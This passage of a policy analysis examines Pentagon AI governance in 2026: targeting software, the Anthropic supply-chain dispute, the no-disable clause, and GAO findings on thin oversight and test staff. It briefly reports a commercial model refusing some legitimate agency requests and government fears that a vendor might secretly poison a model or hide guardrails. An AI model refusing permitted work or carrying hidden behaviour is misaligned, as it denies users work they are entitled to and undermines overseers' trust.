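The directive covers weapons, but some of the most consequential military AI is not part of a weapon. The Maven Smart System, which Palantir built, analyses intelligence and helps staff choose what to strike. Small Wars Journal cites a New Yorker report that a person needed only four clicks to get from identifying a target to destroying it. The system has drawn scrutiny since the strike on the Iranian girls' school, which killed 175 people. By 2016 the school was no longer part of a Revolutionary Guard compound. The technology scholar Kevin Baker blamed officials for failing to update a database to show this, and others for building a system fast enough to make the failure lethal.

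The directive treats software in a weapon that suggests targets to the operator as a semi-autonomous function and requires testing. Software that does the same job from a headquarters is probably exempt from this requirement because the directive excludes systems that are not weapons, even though the same mistake could kill the same people.

CSIS proposes to close this gap by counting as an autonomous weapon system any "agent", whether in a munition or in the software that commands it, that can select and engage targets without further human intervention. This makes sense because the present definition depends on what a system does, so it should not matter whether the deciding software sits in the drone or on a server. But the new definition would not cover a tool that only recommends targets, and staff using Maven still approve the strikes. Bondar and Mande also say the directive would apply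 to any agent whose actions "can lead to a kill". That is far broader and might take in a program that translates intercepted messages, so they would need to choose between the two standards.

The broad version would be hard to run because the under secretaries could not review every program that contributes to a strike. If they tried, they would have less time for weapons that kill without anyone's approval. Tan is more cautious, asking the Pentagon to clarify where "agentic" systems fit without insisting that they belong with autonomous weapons. These AI systems plan and carry out several steps and propose courses of action to a commander.

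One compromise would be to apply the directive's tests to targeting software and reserve senior review for software that can launch an attack by itself. The tests would need an addition, because software can work perfectly and still recommend striking a school if its records are old. The directive's rules for autonomous weapons offer a model, since reviewing officials must verify before a weapon enters service that someone is monitoring changes in its "data inputs". Applying that duty to targeting software might have caught the outdated record in Iran, but only if someone had noticed that the site had changed.

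### After the September deadline

The update was due on September 3, but no revised directive had appeared publicly by early December, and the Pentagon is not known to have announced a delay or a classified version. Hegseth may have missed the deadline or signed something without publishing it. The memo's classified annex, due the same day, could also contain rules on weapons. If Hegseth signed a new directive by September 3, the defence committees should have heard by October 3, but no such notice is public. A secret directive would break with practice, since the Pentagon published both the 2012 and 2023 versions. The 2023 text presumably remains in force.

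In November, Hegseth issued corrected guidance to speed up buying and fielding weapons that shoot down drones (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*). The guidance is separate from Directive 3000.09, which already exempts many such weapons from senior review if an operator supervises them and they defend a base or ship.

His plan for a new Autonomous Warfare Command could matter more. *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that he announced it on September 30, with a target date of October 1, 2027. The command would have "service-like authorities", and Hegseth wants it to "fuse procurement with operations" so that front-line units and engineers can adapt weapons quickly. Under the directive, whoever develops an autonomous weapon must submit it for review by senior officials outside their own organisation,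 and Hegseth has not publicly proposed to change that. But the directive makes the heads of the military departments, Special Operations Command and the defence agencies responsible for testing weapons and submitting them. A new command that develops its own weapons is not on that list, so the Pentagon will have to decide who tests and submits the command's weapons.

*Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) quotes a November 30 memo in which the command's planning team wrote that, if Congress does not pass the necessary legislation, the secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary". The reported passages do not mention weapons reviews, but if Hegseth transferred the senior approvals to the command, one commander would buy the weapons, use them and decide whether they were ready. That would require a change to the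 directive, or at least a waiver, and therefore a notice to Congress. The planners intend to discuss the command's acquisition powers with Congress by December 31, which gives members a chance to ask who will approve its weapons.

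## Who decides how the military may use a company's AI

In an AI strategy dated January 9, 2026, five months before the memo, Pete Hegseth ordered officials to write "any lawful use" into every contract through which the Pentagon buys AI services. Under that standard, a supplier may not forbid any use that the law allows. Anthropic refused to drop two limits on how its AI could be used, and the resulting dispute explains much of the suspicion of suppliers in the memo.

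### The dispute with Anthropic

Most of the public evidence comes from the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), which Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California issued on August 27. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon gave the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. By January 2026 the company's terms for military customers allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but they had always prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon did not treat these limits as a security problem at first, and it gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance while they were in force.

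The dispute began in autumn 2025, when Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's internal AI platform. The Pentagon wanted Anthropic to drop all its restrictions. Anthropic gave up most of them but kept those on lethal autonomous warfare and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably. His main argument on surveillance was that AI makes possible things that "existing law was not written to address". A good enough model would resolve the first objection, but greater capability would make the gap in the law more serious.

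Hegseth met Amodei on February 24. He called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but said that other vendors had never raised them and "would never hold any veto power" over the Pentagon. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, a label that shuts a company out of sensitive defence procurement. He might instead use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the limits. According to Venable's *Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Declaration Raises Federal Contractor Concerns* (2026), some senators called this an "incoherent and extreme position". They had a point, since Hegseth was treating Claude as both a danger to national security and indispensable.

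Amodei refused in public on February 26. The next day Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving agencies such as the Pentagon six months to phase it out. About an hour later, Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. He signed the formal designation on March 3. On March 4 Emil Michael, who had negotiated for the Pentagon and written its risk assessment, emailed Amodei a new draft of the contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here".

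In that four-page assessment, Michael argued that Anthropic's terms gave the company an "operational veto". He later told the court that in December the company had said the Pentagon would have to call it in real time for an exception to one of its limits. If that is accurate, a commander had good reason to object, although Anthropic was offering a way around its own rule. Michael also cited an Anthropic executive who had questioned Claude's use in a military operation, but Amodei had told the Pentagon before the designation that the company did not object to that use.

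### Two courts, two statutes

Hegseth relied on two statutes with different routes of appeal, so Anthropic went to two courts on March 9. They reached opposite results.

| | District court in California | Appeals court in Washington (D.C. Circuit) |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Risk it describes | An "adversary" may sabotage or "otherwise subvert" a system | Someone may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product |
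| Temporary relief | Granted March 26 | Refused April 8 |
| Decision | For Anthropic on most claims, August 27 | For the Pentagon, 2–1, September 25 |

Lin found that officials had retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism and had punished it without giving it a chance to respond. The government conceded that Hegseth had no statutory basis for banning defence contractors from all dealings with the company. Lin's ruling was about the penalties the Pentagon imposed in addition to choosing its vendor. She did not hold that a supplier may impose its terms, and she wrote that the Pentagon was "undisputedly free to select the AI vendor of its choice".

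The D.C. Circuit's majority accepted the Pentagon's fear that Anthropic might alter Claude's design so that it would not perform functions the Pentagon considered necessary and authorised by contract, according to *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026). The ruling lets the Pentagon keep removing Claude from its systems and barring it from defence work. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) quotes the ruling's central reasoning, that the test is "*what* Anthropic does, not *why* Anthropic does it". The majority read "manipulate" to mean skilfully arranging or controlling something, and "deny" to mean declining to allow it, so neither word required bad intent.

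Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress had aimed the act at "nefarious actors" who work by deception. She warned that the majority's reading makes a contractor a risk as soon as it is "willing and able to enforce contractual restrictions" that the Pentagon thinks unreasonable. CCIA, a technology trade association that filed a brief supporting Anthropic, shares her concern. The concern is fair because, although the majority said it feared changes to the software, its definitions are broad enough to cover an openly agreed licence term.

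Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that Judge Neomi Rao called Claude "a fundamental black box" at the May hearing. That is a reason for caution about every large AI model. Lin wrote that the government conceded Claude was no riskier in this respect than its rivals, which left Anthropic's attitude as the only difference.

On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The company argues in its petition that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands (summarized in Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). On November 20, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case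 Next?* that the court would agree, because it had reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three cases is a small sample, and the September ruling stands unless the court changes it.

Other defence contractors still face some uncertainty about how they may use Claude. Government lawyers told Lin's court that the designation under § 3252 would not stop a contractor from using Claude for non-military work, or even from using it under a general licence to write software for a national security system. The law firm Wiley lists these assurances in *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*. Lin then found that designation unlawful, so a cautious contractor would want the same assurances about the one that survived.

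### What eight other suppliers can replace

On May 1, the Pentagon announced agreements for "lawful operational use" with eight companies that accepted its standard. Under a standard federal contract, a supplier that disagrees with the Pentagon's lawyers about what is lawful must normally keep working while it pursues the dispute.

The agreements are also the administration's reply to the objection that it is throwing away a leading supplier. Hegseth himself had praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities", and officials kept talking to Anthropic about its newer model, Mythos, after he designated the company. The administration argues that losing one supplier matters less when it has several.

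The reply is valid but incomplete, because the military has less choice than a list of eight companies suggests. OpenAI, Google and SpaceX develop leading models. Reflection had not publicly released one when Warren wrote in July. Nvidia is best known for chips, while Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle matter to the military largely because they run computing infrastructure. Switching also takes time, even when a good substitute exists. In March the Pentagon gave its offices 180 days to remove Anthropic's products, and trade associations told Lin's court that their members might have to re-engineer what they sell to the government.

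It is harder to judge whether the penalties will drive other suppliers away. CCIA thinks the uncertainty will put commercial technology firms at risk if they work with the military. But Anthropic estimated that the full set of penalties would cost it billions of dollars in 2026 revenue, and a rival that saw that figure might well sign.

### Switching off a system and refusing a use

Hegseth's phrase "veto power" covers both the technical power to shut down or change a system that forces are already using and a contract term that forbids certain uses of it. A company can have either without the other, and on the evidence before Lin, Anthropic had only the contract term.

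The Pentagon uses a fixed copy of Claude. Once it is in place, Anthropic cannot access it, alter it, shut it down or see what the military asks it to do. To change the model, Anthropic has to train a replacement, which the Pentagon and its cloud providers test before installing it. Lin's order describes the limits on use as "purely contractual".

The government's case changed as this became clear. On March 17 Michael warned that Anthropic might shut Claude off during an operation. A week later he wrote only about the risk in updates, and government lawyers eventually argued that the company might secretly "poison" a future version. Lawfare describes the same worry as one about undisclosed guardrails reflecting the company's private morality. This argument is more serious, because testers can miss behaviour that appears only in rare circumstances. But a company planning to hide a limit in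 its model would have little reason to spend months arguing for that limit in a contract.

The memo's no-disable clause is mainly about the technical power. Its wording, in Section 2(c) of the White House text, rewards a slow reading:

- Agencies must "ensure" the result "through contractual clauses or other means". A promise not to switch a system off leaves the supplier able to do so, which means that the "other means" may have to include running a copy on government servers.
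- The clause applies to any "commercial entity", so it covers the company that hosts a model as well as the one that trained it. A cloud provider can often stop a system more easily than its developer can.
- The test is whether the company "possesses the capability". Its record and intentions are irrelevant, much as they were to the D.C. Circuit's majority.
- What it must not be able to do is "prevent use of" an AI system, "disable or degrade" it, or "materially modify" it without the government's knowledge and approval. "Materially" presumably lets a supplier make small repairs by itself, but the memo doesn't define the word.
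- The system must be one that "our men and women depend on for their missions". A company that declines to sell its next model would not obviously breach this, because nobody depends on that model yet.

Only "prevent use of" could plausibly cover a contractual limit. But in ordinary English, a rental company that forbids customers to take a car abroad has not prevented use of the car. Hegseth had already written "any lawful use" into Pentagon policy in January. The White House could have copied that phrase into the memo if it wanted the same rule for every agency, and the fact that it did not is a good argument for the narrow reading.

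### A supplier that forbids one lawful use

Suppose a company licenses a model that sorts intelligence reports to an intelligence agency outside the Pentagon, and its terms forbid the agency to build profiles of Americans from purchased location records. The agency's lawyers think such profiles are lawful. Hegseth's January order would require the Pentagon to reject that term before signing, but this agency has only the memo for guidance.

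The agency runs its own copy of the software, which will produce a profile if an analyst asks for one, so the company has placed no technical barrier to this use. The company might sue for breach of contract, but a supplier that sues the federal government on a contract can normally win money, not an order to stop. On these facts, the company lacks the "capability to prevent use of" the system.

An agency lawyer could argue the opposite, that the term does stop the profiles in practice because officials generally obey the contracts they sign. The D.C. Circuit's ruling would support this, because if declining to allow something can count as "denying" a product's operation, it might also count as preventing its use. But the court was interpreting a different text, and the memo refers to use of a *system*, which is still available for all other uses.

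Small changes to the facts alter the result:

| Where the limit is | What the company can do | Does the no-disable clause apply? |
|---|---|---|
| In the contract; the agency runs its own copy | Object or sue | Probably not |
| In the contract; the company runs the model and may suspend service | Cut the agency off | Yes, even if it never does |
| In the model, which refused such requests from the start | Nothing after delivery | Doubtful |
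| In a new version, which refuses what the old one allowed | Offer the new version | Yes, if the change reaches the agency without its knowledge and approval |

Refusals built into a model complicate the question of who decides. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of its requests. Anthropic worked with the government to fix this, and nothing in the court record suggests that the agency suspected malice. Still, a military user in a hurry would see such a refusal as a system failure. The best protection is to test the model on realistic requests before buying it, since a contract that allows every lawful use is little help if the model refuses.

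OpenAI and the Pentagon reportedly agreed to a "safety layer", which Amodei dismissed as "safety theater" in an internal message that the press obtained. If OpenAI could use this layer to block requests on a deployed system, it would have more technical control than Anthropic ever had over its fixed copies. The public evidence does not settle whether OpenAI can do this.

### What counts as a pattern, and who may excuse it

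The termination clause requires agencies to end contracts with companies that have "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" inconsistent with Section 2. In *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026), the law firm Crowell & Moring reads the clause as aimed at companies that "wish to limit how the government uses their products". The administration may well use the clause that way, but this reading goes beyond the text, because the clause requires conduct rather than just a wish and Section 2 does not mention limits on use.

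Section 2 creates a further difficulty because its orders are addressed to agencies. A company cannot directly disobey an instruction that agencies must "ensure" something. Its conduct can be inconsistent with the policy only by making the policy harder to carry out. A company that insisted on the power to suspend service in one negotiation after another would show a fairly clear pattern of such conduct.

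The supplier in the hypothetical is harder to classify. If it asks for its one limit in a single contract, it has not acted repeatedly. If it puts the same limit in ten contracts, an agency could call that a pattern, and the company could call it one policy that ten buyers accepted. The word "repeatedly" does not help much, because a pattern already implies repetition. The word should therefore add a requirement, but an official could just as easily treat it as emphasis.

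Three other phrases limit what an agency can do:

- "Conduct" should not include criticism of the government. Lin found that officials had broken the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its public statements, and a file of press cuttings would invite the same claim.
- "To the maximum extent permissible by law" restricts termination for default. A supplier that relies on a term the agency signed has not failed to perform, so the agency would usually have to end the contract for convenience instead.
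- The clause applies to particular categories of sensitive government systems, which it identifies by reference to a 2014 information security law. It does not obviously extend to every contract a company has with an agency.

Its treatment of subcontractors has the opposite effect. An agency has no direct contract with a subcontractor, so it would have to either make the main contractor find a replacement or end the main contract too. This could happen often, because AI developers commonly supply the military through another company's platform, as Anthropic did.

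The head of an agency may, but need not, set up a process for granting waivers that let the agency keep the supplier. Besides the one-year limit, each waiver must come with risk mitigation and extra oversight. The company has no stated right to request a waiver or answer the accusation against it. Lin's ruling suggests that the Constitution may provide some of this protection, since she held that Anthropic was entitled to notice and a chance to respond before the government labeled it a security risk and excluded it from federal work.

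The best-documented cancellation happened before the memo, so it does not show how the clause works. The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a legal blog, reproduces the D.C. Circuit's order of April 8, two months before the memo, in which the judges noted that the Pentagon had already cancelled its contracts with Anthropic. The designation rested on the supply-chain statutes. Waivers could easily escape notice, since the memo requires agencies to report them only to two White House officials.

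Congress could ask the companies instead, as Warren did in July when she demanded the text of their contracts. But according to Crowell & Moring, Trump signed an executive order on November 20 that requires contractors to tell the White House and the contracting agency about such requests immediately, and to follow instructions to withhold communications that officials consider privileged. A signed contract does not seem privileged, but emails in which the company and agency argued over its terms might be.

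### Officials, suppliers or Congress

Hegseth wrote in February that the commander in chief and the American people would determine the fate of the armed forces, "not unelected tech executives". The America First Policy Institute (AFPI) made a more careful version of this argument in the only outside brief that supported the government in the D.C. Circuit. It argued that decisions about the conduct of war belong to officials who answer to the president and the public. It also argued that a vendor able to withhold, alter or put conditions on critical technology creates an operational risk, even if it doesn't intend sabotage.

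AFPI is right about companies withholding or altering their AI. A unit that has planned an attack around a system cannot have a company switch it off halfway through, however good the company's reasons. Conditions that both sides agree to in advance are different. Amodei accepted that the military, not private companies, makes military decisions, and offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. A company that will not sell its product for one purpose leaves commanders free to pursue that purpose with another product, at least while one exists. A group of former service secretaries and retired senior officers evidently saw no threat in this, since they filed a brief on Anthropic's side.

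The argument for letting suppliers limit military use of their AI is that the law has not caught up with the technology. ACLU and CDT (2026) told the D.C. Circuit that Anthropic's guardrails matter because the Pentagon and other agencies already collect so much data, and AI tools make that data more dangerous. That is a good reason to want limits, but a company's contract is a poor way to impose them. Anthropic could not see whether the military obeyed its terms. The limits also applied to only one supplier, which had already bargained away most of its other restrictions and could have given up these too. The limits probably did more good by starting a public argument than they could have done by restraining anyone.

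Suppliers' one real claim to authority is that they know where their models fail. This supports Anthropic's position on weapons better than its position on surveillance. If a developer's tests show that a model cannot reliably tell a soldier from a civilian, a commander should want to know. The contract could record such findings as operating limits, and a commander who exceeded them would do so knowingly and take responsibility. The military would still make the decision, but with the benefit of the developer's knowledge. An AI company has no special competence to decide whether the government ought to profile its own citizens, because that is not an engineering question.

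CFR's Nguyen wants Congress to draw that line, and on surveillance his argument is the strongest. A statute would bind every agency and every supplier, so no company would have to risk its business to defend a limit. Congress could also settle the dispute between Henderson and her colleagues by stating whether a supply-chain risk requires hostile intent. An early Lawfare analysis argued that Claude raised some reliability concerns from the government's point of view, but that the supply-chain-risk designation exceeded what the law authorised. A clearer statute would let the Pentagon act on such concerns without treating an American company as a saboteur.

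The drawback is the wait. Until Congress acts, "any lawful use" turns every gap in the law into a permission.

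## Whether the Pentagon can oversee its own use of AI

A company that has accepted "any lawful use" of its model and cannot see what the military does with it cannot supervise that use, so oversight falls to the government. In Section 1 of the White House text, Trump promises to speed up deployment "while maintaining rigorous oversight". Commanders and agency heads are accountable for how their organisations use AI, and he says their accountability must keep pace with the technology.

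Horowitz doubts that this White House will take such language seriously. Officials who do will still need people and tools. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, provides the best public evidence on whether they have both.

### What a commander would need

Consider a commander whose unit receives software that picks out enemy vehicles in drone video. To answer for its use, she needs at least four things:

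- test results from conditions like hers, since software that works over desert may fail over snow;
- staff who compare what the software reports with what was really there, and who notice if it gets worse;
- a record of which version was running and who approved it;
- someone with the authority to withdraw the software, and a way to carry on without it.

The memo requires testing, and systems that officials can monitor and correct, but it does not assign anyone to do the monitoring or say how poor results must be before someone has to act. Because the no-disable clause prevents the supplier from withdrawing the software, a government official has to be able to do it, and the memo does not name one.

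Few units could do all of this alone, so they depend on central offices, especially the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), which writes AI policy and provides tools and training, and the Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (the test office), which independently judges whether new weapons work. The Pentagon reorganised both in 2025.

### How GAO examined the Pentagon's AI

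GAO published *Artificial Intelligence* on October 14, 2026, in response to a Senate committee's report on the fiscal 2025 defence bill. The committee had asked GAO to review how the Pentagon was carrying out and overseeing its guidance on "Responsible AI", the department's name for its approach to making AI safe and trustworthy. The approach rests on ethical principles from 2020, six broad tenets from 2021 and a 2022 plan that divided the work into 64 tasks.

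The Pentagon argues that Responsible AI speeds up adoption because people hesitate to use tools they do not trust. This is hard to reconcile with the memo's complaint that earlier rules slowed adoption. Responsible AI began as a set of restraints on the Pentagon. Hegseth's January 2026 strategy kept the term but added a demand that suppliers not impose restraints of their own. GAO notes that Responsible AI now includes using models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications".

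GAO surveyed ten parts of the department and asked each about one AI project. According to Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), they were the five main armed services (Army, Navy, Air Force, Space Force and Marine Corps), Special Operations Command, Cyber Command, the Defense Intelligence Agency, the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency and the Defense Threat Reduction Agency. The projects included automatic target recognition and agentic AI. EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026) gives the main results:

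| Subject | Answers about the ten projects |
|---|---|
| Continuous monitoring of outputs after deployment | Seven expected it; three did not know |
| Operational risks | Six offices had identified some; four had not |
| Project requirements that match the Responsible AI tenets | Four said there were none |
| Oversight bodies | Nine had established them in guidance or begun to |
| Oversight activities, such as reviews | Seven had taken steps to establish them in guidance |

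The answer about monitoring matters most for NSPM-11, because an office cannot meet the memo's definition of controllability without monitoring a system's outputs. The question was about what would happen after deployment, so the three offices that did not know may not have decided yet. But monitoring is easier to arrange before deployment, when the office can still write it into the contract and assign people to do it.

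The results on oversight bodies look better, but they are based on what the components had put in guidance. GAO did not test whether the bodies had ever rejected a project or whether any of the ten systems worked. A missing requirement also does not prove that a system is unsafe. *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (Eisner, 2026) fairly summarizes what officials said about their own projects, but the audit does not record accidents or violations.

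GAO warned that ten projects cannot represent the whole department. CDAO officials counted 378 AI uses in February 2026 and thought the real total was probably higher. Nobody can oversee a system they do not know about, and the yearly inventories that Trump cancelled would have helped identify such systems, at least for high-impact uses.

The Marine Corps reported that Responsible AI tools were not available in the classified environment. The Pentagon's May agreements put commercial models on classified networks, so at least one service may lack the tools to check AI where the stakes are highest. The Air Force complained about a lack of transparency in the data, algorithms and other characteristics of its suppliers' proprietary models. The memo would have agencies buy more such models from more companies. It requires suppliers to give up control over a deployed system, but not to tell testers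 how they built it.

The components answered the survey between June 12 and August 14, 2025, and GAO's project summaries run only to March 2026. The audit therefore cannot show whether the memo has improved or weakened oversight. It also provides little information about secret programmes, which a public report can describe only in limited detail, or about agencies outside the Pentagon, such as the CIA.

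### The vacant posts and the council that stopped meeting

Much of the press coverage of the audit was about staffing. Bureaucracy Times' *Pentagon Pushes Battlefield AI While Oversight Plan Falls Behind Its Own Targets* (2026) called the oversight office 70% understaffed. The figure is correct, since officials had filled only three of ten authorised posts by February 2026. But those posts belong to the Responsible AI Division, one part of the CDAO. *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026) can give the impression that the whole CDAO had three employees.

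A shortage of seven people is small for a department the size of the Pentagon, and it matters less because the 2022 plan leaves most of the work to the services and agencies. But the division is supposed to give them common methods and advice so that ten organisations do not each have to invent their own. As the Pentagon decentralises its oversight, it has a greater need for a few people at the centre who know what everyone else is doing.

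CDAO officials told GAO that they were unlikely to fill the vacancies or add staff while the office was restructuring. In August 2025 the deputy secretary of defence, Steve Feinberg, had moved the office, which previously reported directly to him, under the under secretary for research and engineering. He said the purpose was to "drive AI adoption", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Realignment of DOD's Chief Digital and AI Officer (CDAO)* (2025). DefenseScoop had already found that a noticeable number of the CDAO's key employees were leaving in 2025.

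The under secretary is Emil Michael, who negotiated with Anthropic and wants to update the autonomous-weapons rules. His position gives him good reasons to want AI in service quickly. But the conflict of interest predates the move, because the CDAO was already responsible for both promoting AI and overseeing it. Even the Responsible AI Division has a mixed job, which CDAO officials described to GAO as building trust through testing and monitoring while also "streamlining policy/regulatory barriers". Still, when the CDAO reported to Feinberg, it had access to someone who could overrule Michael.

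The claim about the council is also correct. The Responsible AI Working Council, the main forum where the services and agencies share information, did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Officials from four components told GAO that during those months they had problems the council might have helped with. The Joint Staff had trouble coordinating its share of the 2022 plan, and the Air Force struggled to find out what others were doing while it set up its own governance system.

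CDAO officials blamed the lapse on other work, including a toolkit for generative AI and a government-wide effort to manage AI risks, so some of the time may have gone to other safety work. The memo neither caused the lapse nor ended it, since the lapse began before Trump returned to office and the council was meeting again ten months before he signed the memo. The council still has no charter that defines its members' duties or how often they should meet, and GAO concluded that it "is at risk of lapsing again".

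### A plan behind its own targets

By April 2026, the Pentagon had completed 35 of the 64 tasks in its 2022 plan, or about 55%. Bureaucracy Times compared this with the Pentagon's own targets of finishing 56% by fiscal 2024, 76% by fiscal 2025 and 84% by fiscal 2026. The department was still one task short of its fiscal 2024 target about 18 months after that year ended. To meet its fiscal 2026 target by September 30, it would have had to finish another 19 tasks in about five months.

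These percentages give every task equal weight, though the tasks can't all be equally important. Naming a Responsible AI lead in each component was one of the first tasks the department completed, and it was presumably easier than building a reliable test. Some of the remaining tasks may be out of date because the plan predates ChatGPT, but if the Pentagon has decided to abandon them, it ought to say which. According to Bureaucracy Times, GAO also found that the CDAO had no measure of whether the completed tasks were making AI systems more trustworthy.

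GAO recommended that the CDAO write a charter for the council and deal with the division's staffing needs. The Pentagon agreed to both in an email. As of late October, GAO still listed both as open, as expected so soon after publication, and there was no completion date.

The department's record on similar promises is mixed. In 2024 it set up a process for reviewing its AI strategy every year, as GAO had asked. It has been slower to work out who belongs to its AI workforce. GAO asked for a timetable for this, and the Pentagon only partly agreed. In August 2024 the department planned to assign codes to the relevant jobs by September 2026, but said it needed more money. By September 2025 it had given GAO no further information. GAO now suggests that Congress consider ordering the Pentagon to carry out older GAO recommendations on the workforce and collaboration, so it apparently does not expect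 the Pentagon's agreement alone to be enough.

The Pentagon's inspector general also noticed the weakness earlier. It examined the CDAO in 2024 and found that the office needed to do more on strategy and policy to govern AI effectively. The review covered only those subjects, but the inspector general said it would consider later evaluating how the office buys and develops AI. That evaluation would be more useful now because it could follow a real system from purchase to use.

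The Pentagon is also poorly organised to learn from its AI purchases. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* found that the department's policy did not require officials to collect lessons from them, including lessons about testing requirements. If one programme office discovered a serious gap in a supplier's tests, the next office to buy from the same company might never hear of it.

### Fewer independent testers

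The cuts to the test office are a clearer case of declining oversight, because they were deliberate. In May 2025 Hegseth ordered the office to shrink from 126 authorised civilian posts to 30 and to end its contractor support within seven days. Defense News' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) describes GAO's review of the results, from which most of these figures come:

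| | Before the cuts | After the cuts |
|---|---|---|
| Civilian posts | 126 | 45 by September 2025 |
| Weapons programmes on the oversight list | 265 in fiscal 2024 | 173 in fiscal 2025 |
| Programmes per post | About 2 | Nearly 4 |

The office dropped about a third of its programmes but lost a much larger share of its posts, so the number of programmes per post almost doubled. The real increase was probably larger, because the earlier staff count leaves out contractors. The office dropped some programmes for good reasons, such as completed testing or cancellation. It dropped others because it decided they no longer needed oversight, and it is hard to know how many of those it would have kept with a full staff.

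GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) found that the reorganisation streamlined some processes, but that the remaining staff had more work than they could handle and lacked the expertise to oversee some programmes. One of the two directorates that the office closed handled strategic initiatives, policy and emerging technologies, presumably including AI. New units for cyber and space may have taken over part of that work. GAO warned of a greater risk that weapons will reach troops with undocumented shortfalls, but it did not identify any that had.

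Weapons developed through the Pentagon's "middle tier" of acquisition, which skips some of the usual steps, are a particular concern. In February 2026, the test office's oversight list covered just 15 of roughly 110 such efforts. The office's staff warned that the services could use this route to avoid legally required operational and live-fire tests. Directive 3000.09 requires autonomous weapons to be tested however the Pentagon buys them, but without the test office's oversight, the service that wants a weapon may be the only one judging the results.

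Hegseth defends his wider changes by saying, "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk." This is a serious argument, because a weapon that arrives two years late can also lead to deaths, however well it was tested. But the Pentagon has to measure operational risk to know whether it has fallen, and that is largely the test office's job. If the new weapons are worse than expected, the Pentagon now has fewer people who could find out before they are used in combat.

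Congress asked the test office to report within 60 days of the 2026 appropriations act on how the cuts had affected testing, but by May the office had not done so. In an August letter to Hegseth, Senator Warren and her colleagues complained that the Pentagon had never provided any analysis to justify the reorganisation (Office of Senator Warren, 2026). Her July complaint about cuts to the civilian-harm offices raises the same concern about AI-assisted targeting.

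The losses extend beyond testing. Defense One (2026) reported that about 110,000 civilians had left the Pentagon within a year of Hegseth's taking office, a net loss of just over 10% after new hires were counted. At least three organisations, including the Joint Staff and the Defense Threat Reduction Agency, had not given Congress the required explanation of their planned cuts. Most of those who left had nothing to do with AI, so the total alone is weak evidence about AI oversight, but the departures make it less likely that an overworked test office could borrow people from elsewhere.

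### What the memo could repair

On the favourable reading, the Pentagon is late rather than negligent, and the memo supplies some of what the Pentagon lacks. The memo orders common test methods, which would help the four offices whose projects had no matching requirements. It also requires the training curriculum to cover AI's limitations as well as its capabilities, and agencies to use special hiring and pay powers to recruit technical experts.

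The joint risk strategy and the test methods were due on October 3, but officials could have met both deadlines without the public seeing anything. Both documents go to the White House for review before publication, and officials have to publish the test methods only "where appropriate". The test range has no completion date.

The contents may also disappoint people who expect a general safety policy. Trump asked for the joint strategy to protect the "confidentiality, integrity, and availability" of critical AI systems, and it must set baseline *security* practices. These would help stop an enemy from corrupting a targeting model, but they would do less to stop a model nobody has tampered with from mistaking a school for a barracks. The test methods matter more for that kind of error, provided that the NSA and the director of national intelligence include realistic trials and do not test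 only for security.

Testing also has to continue after the first approval, because suppliers often replace their models. In December 2025 GAO recommended that the Pentagon revise its weapons-testing policies to involve testers earlier and test in repeated rounds. The Pentagon fully agreed with seven of the report's thirteen recommendations and rejected one outright. New methods under the memo could go further, but repeated testing takes more staff time than a single trial before delivery.

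The main weakness of the favourable reading is that the memo does not mention the CDAO or the test office, set a minimum number of testers or reverse any of the 2025 cuts. Special pay might attract an AI engineer who would otherwise join a technology company, but it does not help if the CDAO is leaving posts empty because of a reorganisation. The reserve of outside experts could help temporarily, but it would not be a good substitute for permanent staff who remember how the last version of a system failed.

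The Pentagon is behind schedule on the 2022 plan and perhaps on the council, since it has done part of the work and agreed to do more. Delay does not explain the cuts to the test office, which Hegseth made on purpose, or the vacancies that officials did not expect to fill. The Pentagon's written standards could well improve over the next year while its ability to apply them remains weaker than in 2024. A charter for the council would cost almost nothing, so it should come soon if the Pentagon meant what it wrote to GAO. Rebuilding the test office would cost much more, and Hegseth would have to accept that he had cut it too far.

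## What Congress has written into law or proposed

The drafts of the fiscal 2027 NDAA would order some of the repairs that the memo leaves out. Neither chamber's version is known to have become law by early December 2026. Members wrote much of the AI language before June 5, so it reflects their earlier concerns more than their reaction to Trump's memo.

### What is already law

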